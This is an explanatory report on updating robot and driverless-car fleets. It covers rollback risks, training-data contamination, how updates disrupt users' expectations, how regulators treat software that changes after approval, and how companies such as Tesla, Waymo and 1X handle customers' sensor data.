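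In a rollback attack, an attacker exploits faulty version checks to make a machine install older software with known weaknesses, as described in a security advisory reproduced by Vulners. A machine can block this by refusing any version number lower than its current one, but it would then also refuse the operator's own rollback. The operator can still roll back by signing the old policy again under a higher number, for example by releasing version 7's policy as version 9. The signature only confirms who approved the release, so someone still has to check that the old policy works with the current settings.

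### What a withdrawn release leaves behind

Rolling back the robots doesn't reset the learner, which still has the withdrawn version's weights and recordings. In the loop's notation, the policy after version 8 is $\mathrm{Train}(\pi_8, D_8)$. If version 8 squeezed milk cartons too hard, version 9 could inherit the fault from either the weights or the recordings.

Suppose the fifty supermarket robots produce 20,000 episodes a day, and the learner trains on the last 30 days. If all fifty run version 8 for six days, its recordings make up 20% of the training set. If only five run it, the share is 2%. A small canary group therefore limits contamination of the training data as well as the number of burst cartons. The share could be much higher in a system like LWD, which drew about half of each training batch from new data.

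The harm these recordings do depends on the training method. Many of the squeezed cartons would have reached the shelf without bursting, and a success detector would count those attempts as successes. A method that copies successes, such as CEL, could then teach the next policy to squeeze again. HG-DAgger would mainly copy the corrections people made when they took over, which could help remove the fault.

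Deleting all of version 8's data would therefore discard the best examples of what went wrong. The operator should probably restart training from version 7's weights, keep the data on version 8's failures and human corrections, and recheck version 8's successes before training the policy to imitate any of them. This requires a record of which version produced each movement, as the 96-robot system kept.

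Some of the data contamination happens after the rollback, because shop staff who have cleaned up burst milk cartons may shelve milk by hand for weeks, even though version 7 handles cartons well. The operator might have to ask the shops to let the robots try again.

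## What updates do to the expectations of users and operators

Shop staff who keep shelving milk by hand after a rollback are acting on an outdated mental model of their robot, meaning their working belief about when it will succeed, fail or need help. A mental model is different from trust, which is how willing a person is to rely on the machine. Two shop assistants could trust the robot equally even if only one knows that it drops tall cartons.

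People use their mental models of a robot or vehicle to decide what to watch. A release that makes fewer mistakes can therefore lead to more broken goods in a shop if nobody is watching for the mistakes it does make.

### How a better release can make the pair worse

For each kind of product $c$, write $e_c$ for the number of items the robot mishandles and $g_c$ for the share of those mistakes that staff catch in time. The number of mistakes that get past both is

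$$E = \sum_c e_c\,(1 - g_c)$$

Suppose version 7 mishandles 100 of 1,000 items, all of them tall cartons. Staff know about the cartons and catch 90 of these mistakes, so 10 get through. Version 8 mishandles only 60 items, of which 20 are tall cartons and 40 are glass jars. The jars are negative flips, meaning that version 7 handled them correctly. Staff still watch the cartons and catch 18 of those 20 mistakes, but they happen to catch only 4 of the 40 mistakes with jars. Now 38 mistakes get through, nearly four times as many as before, although the robot makes 40% fewer.

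Once staff catch 90% of the jar mistakes too, only 6 mistakes get through, compared with 10 under version 7, although 4 of the 6 are jars that version 7 would have handled correctly. The harm lasts until people relearn which mistakes to expect. Staff who sweep up a broken jar every morning will do so within days, but a driver might encounter a new fault only once in several years, and by then the car will have had many more releases.

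### The compatibility experiment

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measured this effect in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the earlier test of two releases, the score was 860 of 900, or 95.6%.

In the experiment, online workers judged whether simulated products on an assembly line were defective, with advice from a classifier. They had to learn from experience when the advice was wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter paper on the same work, reports that each person worked for 150 rounds and that at round 75 the researchers replaced the classifier, which was right 80% of the time, with one that was right 85% of the time. Some people got a new classifier that made no new kinds of error, while others got an equally accurate one that made errors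 in cases where the old one had been reliable.

The compatible update improved the joint results. The incompatible update was five points more accurate than the old classifier, but the joint results were worse than with the old classifier. No one could have predicted these outcomes from accuracy alone, because an update that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% can have a compatibility anywhere between 81% and 100%.

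Performance fell after the update, then recovered as people relearned the system. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) points out that relearning takes longer when users can't find out what changed.

The problem could be smaller or larger in a working fleet than in the experiment. The workers could reject bad advice before it had any effect, whereas a driver has to notice that the car is already doing something wrong. The workers also had 75 rounds to learn each classifier's weaknesses. But they depended on the classifier for nearly every decision, while a shop assistant only glances at the robot now and then.

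### Training that penalises lost cases

Bansal and colleagues also tested ordinary retraining on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that it doesn't produce compatible updates. Their remedy adds a penalty for new errors to the training objective. With $\ell$ for the new model's error on an example, the learner minimises

$$\sum_{\text{all cases}} \ell \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{old model right}} \ell$$

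If $\lambda$ is 1, an example that the old model got right counts twice. A higher $\lambda$ preserves more of the old successes but gives less weight to fixing the old failures. For example, the penalty might save 30 of the 40 lost cases and give up 40 of the 80 newly gained ones. Compatibility would rise from 95.6% to 98.9%, and accuracy would fall from 94% to 93%. That could be a good exchange for a robot that people supervise closely. The lost point of accuracy would be harder to justify in a driverless car, because it has no driver whom a change in behavior could surprise.

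The penalty treats all lost cases alike, although the ones somebody relied on matter most. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user. One variant greatly improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy for some users and worsened it for others. This approach also produces separate models for each user, which a fleet with one shared policy can't use. An operator could instead give extra weight to cases most users rely on, such as stopping for a person in front of the machine.

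Nobody appears to have tested this kind of training on a fleet of physical robots. It would be harder there because a robot's results on the same task vary between attempts, so whether the old model got the task right can only be estimated.

### Whether people notice a change

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people notice an unannounced update. Participants looked for matches to historical photographs among the results of a face recognition model. In each of eight trials, the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model, without notice. Participants had trouble noticing the switches. In a second study, ten regular users of a photo identification site kept diaries for two weeks while switching between the two models themselves, and came up with conflicting theories of how the models differed.

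People's stated trust is a poor guide to what they will do after an update. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) changed a model's explanations but kept its recommendations the same. When people knew something about the subject, which was loan defaults, their trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations fitted what they already believed. But the study found no reliable change in how often people followed the recommendations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had lowered its performance. So if an operator surveys customers after a release and finds their trust unchanged, it has learned little about whether they know the system's new weaknesses.

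### Drivers

*Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates* (Kim, 2024), a University of Iowa dissertation, is the most direct study of drivers. It examined how well drivers understand advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS), such as adaptive cruise control, after an update. Trying a new collision warning and intervention system made people more confident that they understood it but did not improve their understanding. With a system that helps control the car, experience improved understanding but not necessarily confidence. People found the new system easier where it matched the old one and harder where the two conflicted.

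The difference may arise because drivers use steering assistance continuously and see what it does, while a collision system rarely acts. If so, drivers won't learn the limits of emergency functions through use, however long they have the car. Similarly, AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping comprehension of ADAS across different road users* found that owners of these systems tended to be more confident but did not seem to have better mental models of them.

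Other studies show how drivers learn a system that stays the same. Salehi and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten drivers after a working week with Tesla's Autopilot. Most understood the system well, but there were gaps in their knowledge of its limits in city driving. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 newcomers to Autopilot for a month and found they learned the sequence of attention reminders that the car gives before it locks them out. If drivers learn a machine's timing this closely, a release that changes the timing could surprise them even if the new timing is better.

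These samples are small, and none of the three research groups followed drivers through a series of real releases. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends that long-term studies include changes in what the car can do, and that they record software versions so researchers can trace a decline in drivers' readiness to its cause.

There is even less evidence about workers and householders whose robots change. No published study appears to have followed them before and after a retrained policy arrived. The nearest evidence comes from other household devices. Mohanty and colleagues cite interviews in which unclear update notices confused smart-home users, who wanted more control. But a thermostat that behaves oddly is only annoying, so these findings may underestimate how much people would mind unexpected behavior from a robot with arms.

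### People who meet the whole fleet

Other road users also learn what to expect from a fleet's vehicles. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, but have since become assertive. A San Francisco driver who had learned to go first would now be wrong about every Waymo in the city, and because she isn't a customer, she receives no release notes about the change.

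Waymo's remote assistants, by contrast, see many cars a day and can relearn quickly, but a release can also change which questions reach them. Suppose cars send 1,000 requests a day about whether to go ahead, and the right answer to 50 of them is "wait". If a new release handles 800 of the easy cases by itself, the assistants get 200 requests, including the same 50, so the share that need "wait" rises from 5% to 25%. An assistant in the habit of answering "go" is then more likely to make a serious mistake on any given request. During a staged rollout, the same assistant may also deal with both versions within a minute, so the screen should show which one each car is running. It isn't clear how well companies prepare assistants for such changes. The Office of Senator Markey (2026) found that their policies, standards and required qualifications for this job vary widely.

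Emergency crews have less time to learn and more at stake. In July 2026 NHTSA reported "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, including by blocking ambulances. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) covers one such case. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that an officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's speaker, then got in and drove it away. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way, and the head of the ambulance service did not believe the delay affected any patient.

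These incidents show that the cars handle emergency scenes badly, and how much crews depend on knowing what a car will do and how to move it. They don't show that an update had upset what the crews expected. GHSA (2025), the association of state highway safety offices, has produced an online course with Waymo for police, firefighters, ambulance staff and tow-truck operators. A new software release can make such a course out of date. KTVU reported in *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* that, after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo changed how its cars cross junctions with dark traffic lights and planned to update its training on stalled cars.

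Some people expect a fleet to learn in ways it doesn't. An Austin school district official told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, and that "the Waymos were not learning". Waymo paid each ticket on time, but even twenty citations could not change how the cars drove until engineers changed the software.

### Notices, explanations and practice

Release notes are the easiest remedy, and they are most useful when they include results from the paired tests that an operator runs before release. From a note such as "handles tall cartons better, but watch it with glass jars", shop staff learn where to look, which they can't learn from "improved handling". Few operators would want to publish the warning about glass jars. They also may not know about the problem, because complete testing is impractical, which Mohanty and colleagues give as one reason why companies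 update silently or say little.

Many drivers would not read the notes. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), most road users preferred to learn about driver assistance by trial and error, ahead of videos and the owner's manual. That is unsafe when an update means the car no longer brakes for something. A notice to the owner can also miss the driver, who may have rented or borrowed the car or bought it second-hand. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) has surveyed such drivers for this reason. A message on the car's screen the first time each driver uses a changed function would reach more of them.

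Explanations during use can help people who skip the release notes. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) tested 120 people with videos of three events in which the driver had first misunderstood why the car acted as it did. The researchers showed some of them explanations of the car's behaviour to see whether they would reject the driver's mistaken belief. The study tested understanding of past events in one version of the software. Explaining what the car has done doesn't warn users that a later update will change how it behaves.

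Practice comes closer to what drivers need, but in experiments by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) it meant driving on a closed course, which is too expensive to repeat for every release. Operators therefore need to decide which updates justify training. Gaspar, Carney and Mason, in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, propose measuring how much an update changes the connections between a system's parts and its user. This would work for a new button or warning, but a retrained policy can behave very differently while the connections stay the same. For fleet learning, the number and seriousness of lost cases is probably a better measure.

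*Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, a St. Louis American feature promoting Toyota's safety research, reports that drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to functions they don't operate, such as automatic emergency braking. That is reasonable if updates only improve the function. But drivers need to know if it stops working in a situation where they had come to count on it.

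### Letting people wait or refuse

An owner who can postpone an update can choose a quiet week to get used to it and let others discover its faults first. When Tesla cancelled a faulty release in October 2021, cars that had not yet installed it avoided the fault. People who have had bad experiences with updates often want this control. Mohanty and colleagues cite research showing that many users keep outdated software to avoid disruption.

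The objection to letting owners refuse an update is that it leaves a known hazard on the road, which puts other people at risk too. Suppose a million cars have a fault that injures someone once every 10 million miles, and a release fixes it. If a tenth of the owners refuse the release and each drives 12,000 miles a year, the fault will still injure about 120 people a year. Some of them will be cyclists and pedestrians, who had no say in the decision. The confusion that an update causes, by contrast, fades as drivers relearn how the car behaves.

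This argument is strongest for a narrow fix, such as stopping for school buses. It is weaker for a release that fixes one hazard but also changes many other behaviours, as retraining a shared policy tends to do. An operator can partly separate the two by making the urgent fix a compulsory restriction outside the policy, as Waymo did with flooded roads. Owners could then postpone the retrained policy for a few weeks. If they could postpone it forever, the operator would have many old versions to test and repair, and emergency crews would face cars that look identical but behave differently.

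Operators can also avoid some of the relearning by keeping a few behaviours the same across releases. The best candidates are those people depend on in a hurry: how to stop the machine, how it signals that it needs help, and how a firefighter gets it out of the way. Much of this can sit outside the learned policy, where retraining won't change it. Keeping driving behaviour constant is harder to defend. The way Waymo's cars waited at stop signs was easy to predict but held up the traffic behind, and their present behaviour at emergency scenes needs to change, even though every crew will then have to learn the new behaviour.

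## How regulators treat machines that change after approval

Safety law mostly assumes that a product does not change after approval. An authority tests one car, and the manufacturer builds thousands like it. Fleet learning keeps replacing the policy, so within months the version the authority tested may no longer run on any machine.

Suppose a machine running version 7 of its control policy stops when someone crosses its path and moves off once the person is 2 metres clear. After retraining on field data, version 8 moves off at 1.2 metres. No engineer chose the new distance; the field data included thousands of people who kept walking and hardly any who turned back, so the longer wait seemed to waste time. Version 8 delays fewer people, but it leaves less room for a child who runs back for a dropped toy.

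A regulator can approve the manufacturer's process for updating its machines, approve a range of changes in advance, or allow updates without prior approval and order a correction if one proves unsafe. For cars, the countries that apply UN vehicle regulations mainly approve the process, while the US mainly orders corrections after release.

### Approving the process

Under type approval, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021) covers later software changes. It applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles "that permit software updates".

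The manufacturer must run a software update management system, which is a set of procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. The authority audits and certifies these procedures, but it doesn't test every release. For each update, the manufacturer assesses whether the change affects anything an authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer applies to extend the approval. If it doesn't, the manufacturer records that conclusion and sends the release.

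Each approval also gets a software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* calls it "a dedicated identifier" defined by the manufacturer. An inspector can use it to check whether a car's software matches an approval. But the original regulation requires a new number only when a change leads to an extended or new approval. If the manufacturer decided that retraining had not affected the approval, versions 7 and 8 could carry the same number even though they yield differently.

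This design therefore depends on the manufacturer noticing the change. A programmer who edits a rule knows what she edited, but after retraining, the engineer who fills in the assessment won't know that version 8 yields differently unless somebody tested it with people who turn back. Without that test, a manufacturer could follow every procedure and still miss the change.

The process also starts only after somebody has chosen the training data. A proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) would add an AI management system to the existing ones, covering the data and the model's development. An auditor could then ask how many recordings showed a person turning back, since version 8's behaviour came from those recordings.

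Carmakers have resisted some extensions of the system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France has pressed for identification numbers in each relevant UN regulation. OICA, the carmakers' international body, doubted that this would add much and warned of circular references between the regulations.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Separate UN rules cover how automated cars behave. *UN Regulation No 171* (United Nations, 2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance and has sections on monitoring the system in use, identifying its software and extending an approval after a change. These sections would apply if version 8 ran in a car with a supervising driver.

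The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted new rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system. For version 8, the manufacturer would presumably have to revisit its claims about pedestrians, supply new evidence and watch for problems on the road.

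In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185, on driverless vehicles, a draft, so headlines such as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) were slightly premature. The regulation will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The World Forum also prepared a parallel global technical regulation, which countries without type approval, such as the US, can write into their own law. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring suits a retrained policy better than a single test before sale, but a rare fault could take a long time to appear, as with a small canary group.

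### Approving a range of changes in advance

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to undergo a conformity assessment before sale, in which the provider or an outside body checks them against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 says that changes the provider determined and documented in advance "shall not constitute a substantial modification".

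If these articles applied to version 8, its status would depend on what the provider had originally documented. If the documents had covered distances down to 1 metre, with evidence that 1 metre was safe, the provider could release version 8 without a new assessment. If they had stopped at 1.5 metres, the provider would have to check whether a distance of 1.2 metres affected compliance, and it probably would, for example with the Act's requirements on managing risk.

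A fleet policy may not "continue to learn" in the Act's sense, because the weights on each robot stay fixed until the next release and the learning happens on the operator's servers. This hardly matters for planned changes, which the definition in Article 3 excludes anyway. It matters more for Article 15, which requires providers of systems that continue to learn to deal with feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". For example, a robot that avoids tall cartons stops recording them, which biases the data used to train it. The sensible reading would cover the whole loop, since the provider keeps training the system on data that the system helped to produce. No court has had to decide, because these duties don't apply yet.

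The most developed version of advance approval is for medical devices. Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make any change that stays within the plan without a new application. The agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA wouldn't review a robot that only delivers meals, but the format would suit one:

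| Part of the plan | What it might contain for yielding to people |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retraining on recordings from the same hospitals may move the clearance distance to anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 metres |
| Protocol | The new version must complete 3,000 test crossings without touching anyone, 300 of them with wheelchair users |
| Effects | Moving off sooner leaves less room for people who turn back, so a separate sensor must be able to stop the robot |

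Version 8 falls outside this plan and would need a new application. A version that moved off at 1.8 metres and passed the tests could be released the same day. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 crossings without contact rule out a contact rate above about one in 1,000, but the 300 with wheelchair users rule out only rates above one in 100.

The plan works as long as the manufacturer can list what retraining might change. That is easier for software that gives each scan a single score than for a policy that controls every movement. A version with a clearance of 1.8 metres might also have started approaching people faster from behind, and the plan does not limit that. The plan could add a general condition, such as a cap on the number of regression cases that the previous version passed and the new one fails, but the regression suite also covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

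### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

Robots and cars will meet the AI Act's requirements mostly through other laws. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and stopped them from applying directly to machinery. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The duties for products follow in August 2028.

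| What the AI is part of | Where the rules on AI come from | From when |
|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| A product in Section A of Annex I | The AI Act, as part of the product's usual assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including most robots | The Machinery Regulation, once amended | Planned for 2 August 2028 |
| A car | Vehicle approval law | As the Commission adopts new vehicle rules |

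Machinery and cars are both now in Section B of Annex I to the European Union's AI Act. Under the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), little of the Act applies to Section B products beyond the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, a new article on testing, and closing articles that mostly amend other laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a machine maker should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

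*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The Commission must write into the Machinery Regulation the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, along with its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Section 2 includes the duty to deal with feedback loops, so that duty should apply to robots. The list does not include Article 43 of the AI Act, which exempts changes determined in advance.

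A robot maker would therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification, which also excludes changes that the manufacturer planned. An unplanned change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for certain physical or protective measures, such as new guards that affect the safety controls. This makes sense for a rebuilt press, but Version 8 could make a collision more likely without requiring a new guard, so it might not count as a substantial modification.

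From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure safety functions. As with the AI Act, it is unclear whether a policy whose weights stay fixed between releases counts as self-evolving. A learned policy performs a safety function if it alone decides when the robot may move near people, but the maker can argue that it doesn't if a separate sensor with hand-written rules stops the robot in time whatever the policy does. This separation may therefore reduce the legal work after each retraining, as well as making the safety case easier to maintain.

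The Omnibus makes a similar distinction for the AI Act's classification. AI that only optimises performance or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. AI that chooses a grip height for juice cartons would therefore usually not be a safety component, while AI that decides when to move off after a person has crossed would be.

For about a year and a half, robot makers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation without its new requirements on AI. In the meantime, they may use harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act to show that they comply.

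The new Article 60a could also help with staged rollout. It lets each EU country decide whether providers may test Section B products in real conditions, under a plan agreed with an authority, to check that the products meet the AI Act's requirements. If five shops ran version 8 before anyone had assessed it, such a plan could make clear that this was a test and not a sale.

### Correcting faults afterwards

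US federal regulators would not have to approve version 8 of a car's policy. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, in *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which don't yet cover how a driverless car should behave around people.

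If version 8 turns out to have a safety defect, the manufacturer must by law notify NHTSA and fix the fault free of charge. TecnoAndroid's *NHTSA punta sui richiami OTA per riparare le auto senza officina* reports that US law treats any software change meant to remove a safety risk as a formal recall, even if no car visits a workshop.

A recall can bring reporting requirements as well as a fix. After Waymo's recall over flooded roads, NHTSA asked for an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo had not finished. The agency also required drafts of any letters to owners, eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones.

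Correction lets a good release reach people immediately, and the regulator doesn't have to predict what retraining might change. But someone on the street may be hurt before the procedure starts, and the procedure can be slow. When Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November 2026, it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). California had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A state that controls where driverless cars may operate can act before anyone knows which part of a release is at fault.

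NHTSA is also planning rules that would apply before an incident. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and create tests to measure them. If one of these tests covered a person turning back, version 8 would have to pass it. NHTSA still intends to handle individual incidents through recalls.

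Federal support for approving the process has been mixed this year. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A month later the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress to require safety management systems (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

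### The argument over recalls

Recalls developed as a way to get faulty parts replaced by a mechanic. When Waymo filed a recall in February 2024, it explained that recalls usually tell owners their vehicle needs a repair, but that this one informed the public about a software update that had reached the last of its cars a month earlier (Waymo, 2024). Waymo later finished installing its school-bus fix 15 days before it decided on a recall, and in November 2026 it also filed a recall over officers' hand signals 13 days after completing the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) adds that the school-bus recall didn't affect consumers, because they don't own the cars.

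Wilson reports a broader complaint from Waymo that recall procedures don't reflect how autonomous-driving software continuously improves, and should consider how quickly a company can fix a whole fleet. He doesn't name a spokesperson or a document, so the details of Waymo's position are unclear. But the complaint is understandable, because progress reports on one recall run for about five years. If a company released software every month, the last report would concern a fix made about 60 releases earlier.

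Continuous retraining also makes it hard to tell a repair from an improvement. If version 9 waits a little longer for people than version 8 did, the operator has either corrected a defect or improved a policy that was already good. Under US law, the answer depends on whether version 8 posed an unreasonable risk, which is open to argument. A company that had to file a recall for every safer release would have a reason to release fewer of them, or to describe safety changes as something else.

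Regulators care about whether a fix worked as well as how quickly it arrived. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes NHTSA's reason for reviewing the school-bus remedy: "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date." The recall gave investigators that date and a description of what was supposed to change. A general assurance that the cars keep learning would have given them nothing to check. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, similarly criticizes Waymo's "fuzzy 'learning' recall talk" in the notes to *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

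Proving that a remedy works is harder when the policy keeps changing. Suppose a fleet meets 2,500 stopped school buses a month, and vehicles running the faulty release wrongly passed one in 500. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had cut the rate to below one in 5,000, the operator would need 15,000 encounters without a failure, which would take six months. If the operator released a new version every month, no single version would be on the road long enough to reach that total. The operator would have to combine results from six versions and show, with regression tests, that none of them had undone the fix.

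The part of the dispute that concerns recall letters is easier to settle. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told a recall workshop in November 2026 that what matters is how many cars get repaired, not how many notices go out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *美国 NHTSA 推进车辆召回机制改革，OTA 升级成提升修复率核心路径* that NHTSA applies the same rules to wireless recalls as to others but is exploring more flexible notices. In 2024 Tesla fixed a tyre-pressure fault in about 700,000 cars with a software update before the formal notice came out, but owners still got letters weeks later. By contrast, TecnoAndroid puts the usual completion rate for conventional recalls at only 60% to 75%.

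Sending letters for cars that already have the fix is pointless. But dropping those letters would not answer the question in NHTSA's school-bus review, so the filing, the description of the remedy and the evidence that it works are worth keeping.

### How much retraining makes a new product

None of these regimes has a clear measure of when a retrained policy becomes a different product. The measure has to concern behaviour, which requires choosing what to test and how large a difference to allow. Counting changed weights would not work, because ordinary retraining can adjust billions of weights and barely change how a robot yields, while a small adapter can change it a great deal.

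Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan lets each release shorten the clearance distance by up to 10 centimetres from the previous release. Eight releases could then reduce it from 2 metres to 1.2 without any breaking the limit. Comparing every release with the originally approved version would prevent this. But after a few years that version may not run on current hardware, and it may have faults that make it a poor baseline. A regulator could instead require a full assessment after a fixed period or amount of total change, although any such limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

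Vehicle regulators are already working on how to track approvals as software updates change cars. According to a February 2026 action plan listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Software Updates Workshops (GRVA-WS-SU) reports to GRVA* (2026), Regulation 156 requires vehicles to comply both when they enter the market and at specific times afterward. The plan proposes a numbering system for approvals extended after updates. This would let an inspector trace a car's approvals, but someone would still have to decide which updates need a new approval.

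It is also unclear who is responsible for the new product when a customer does the retraining. Suppose a supermarket chain adapts the shared policy to its own aisles, and its robots start to move off sooner. Where the AI Act applies directly, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by sharing documents and known failure modes and giving access for testing, unless that provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The Commission does not have to copy the article containing these duties into the Machinery Regulation, so the chain and the robot maker may have to settle them by contract.

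## Consent to and control of customers' sensor data

A supermarket chain can negotiate with its robot supplier over recordings from its aisles, but someone who buys a car or a home robot usually gets only the maker's privacy terms and a few settings. Recordings from cars and homes may also be much more private.

### What customers hand over

Video from inside a home can show a medicine bottle or a child. Location data can show where somebody sleeps, works and worships, and a robot's map can show how many bedrooms a home has. When customers take over from the policy, their corrections record how they drive or fold shirts. A remote-operator session is close to letting a stranger into the house, because a company employee looks through the robot's cameras and controls it.

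Consent to run a product is separate from consent to train on its data. A home robot needs images to find a cup, but it can process them on board and discard them seconds later. If it can't open the dishwasher, a remote operator needs the images too, but only until the door is open. Training requires the company to keep the images, and often to show them to labellers. An owner could reasonably want the operator's help but refuse to let the company keep the images.

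Owning data is also different from controlling it. Tesla told customers on its website that "Your Data Belongs to You", according to Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin (2023), in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars*. But a company can copy and use a recording that the customer still owns. Control means deciding whether a clip leaves the machine, who watches it, how long the company keeps it and whether it is used to train the policy. Customers who can't find out whether a particular version of the policy was trained on a clip have little control over that clip, even if they own it.

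### The terms of three companies

Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the owner has to switch on data sharing before the car may send camera recordings for fleet learning. These clips come from the outside cameras and last at most 30 seconds, and Tesla states that it doesn't link them to the owner or the car. After a collision or airbag deployment, however, the car automatically sends a clip along with the car's identification number. Sharing cabin video or up to a minute of sound requires separate permission, and Tesla makes the owner responsible for getting passengers' consent to the sound.

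Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* puts the size of a clip at several megabytes, but clips in Tesla's 2021 training set averaged about 1.5 gigabytes. The cars may now compress video much more, or the older figure may have included data that Tesla added later.

Waymo's riders have less choice. Under its November 2025 privacy policy, Waymo records video inside the car during trips and may use riders' information for research and to improve its products. It records sound only during support calls or when a rider turns on the microphones. The policy lists deleting the account among riders' choices, but not opting out of training. In April 2025, according to TechSpot, a researcher found an unreleased settings page with an option to opt out of having cabin video used to train generative AI. Waymo replied that the page contained placeholder text and that it had no plans to use the data for targeted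 advertising, but its spokesperson confirmed that cabin video helps train models for safety and for finding lost items, according to Digital Trends.

1X planned to deliver its humanoid home robot, NEO, to its first US customers by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. The owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through chores it doesn't know, and 1X's *NEO* product page presents these sessions as a way for the robot to learn. *What The Rise Of Home Humanoid Robots Means For Privacy* (Sandoval, 2026) adds that 1X records the sessions for future learning. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) reports safeguards including owner approval, blurring and no-go zones.

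It is unclear whether owners of 1X's NEO robot can refuse to let their data be used for training. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's promise that "you can always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. But Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that the first buyers must agree to let employees see inside their homes, officially to collect training data. Both could be true if owners must let employees see inside but can refuse later training. 1X's *Privacy Policy* of October 2025 doesn't settle the question, because it covers the company's website and orders and doesn't mention the robot's cameras.

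| | Tesla car | Waymo ride | 1X NEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company receives | Road clips, crash clips, optional cabin video and sound | Cabin video, route, some sound, outside sensor data | Recorded remote sessions and data from chores |
| Default for training | Off for road clips | On, with no listed way to refuse | On, with an opt-out that may not cover early buyers |
| Viewing by people | "Analysis" by Tesla | Service providers may help with analysis | Employees see inside the home in remote sessions |
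| Retention | As long as necessary | Account data while the account is active, other data as long as business purposes require | No stated period for robot data |
| Cost of refusing | None stated for road clips | Presumably no ride without cabin video | No remote help with unfamiliar chores |

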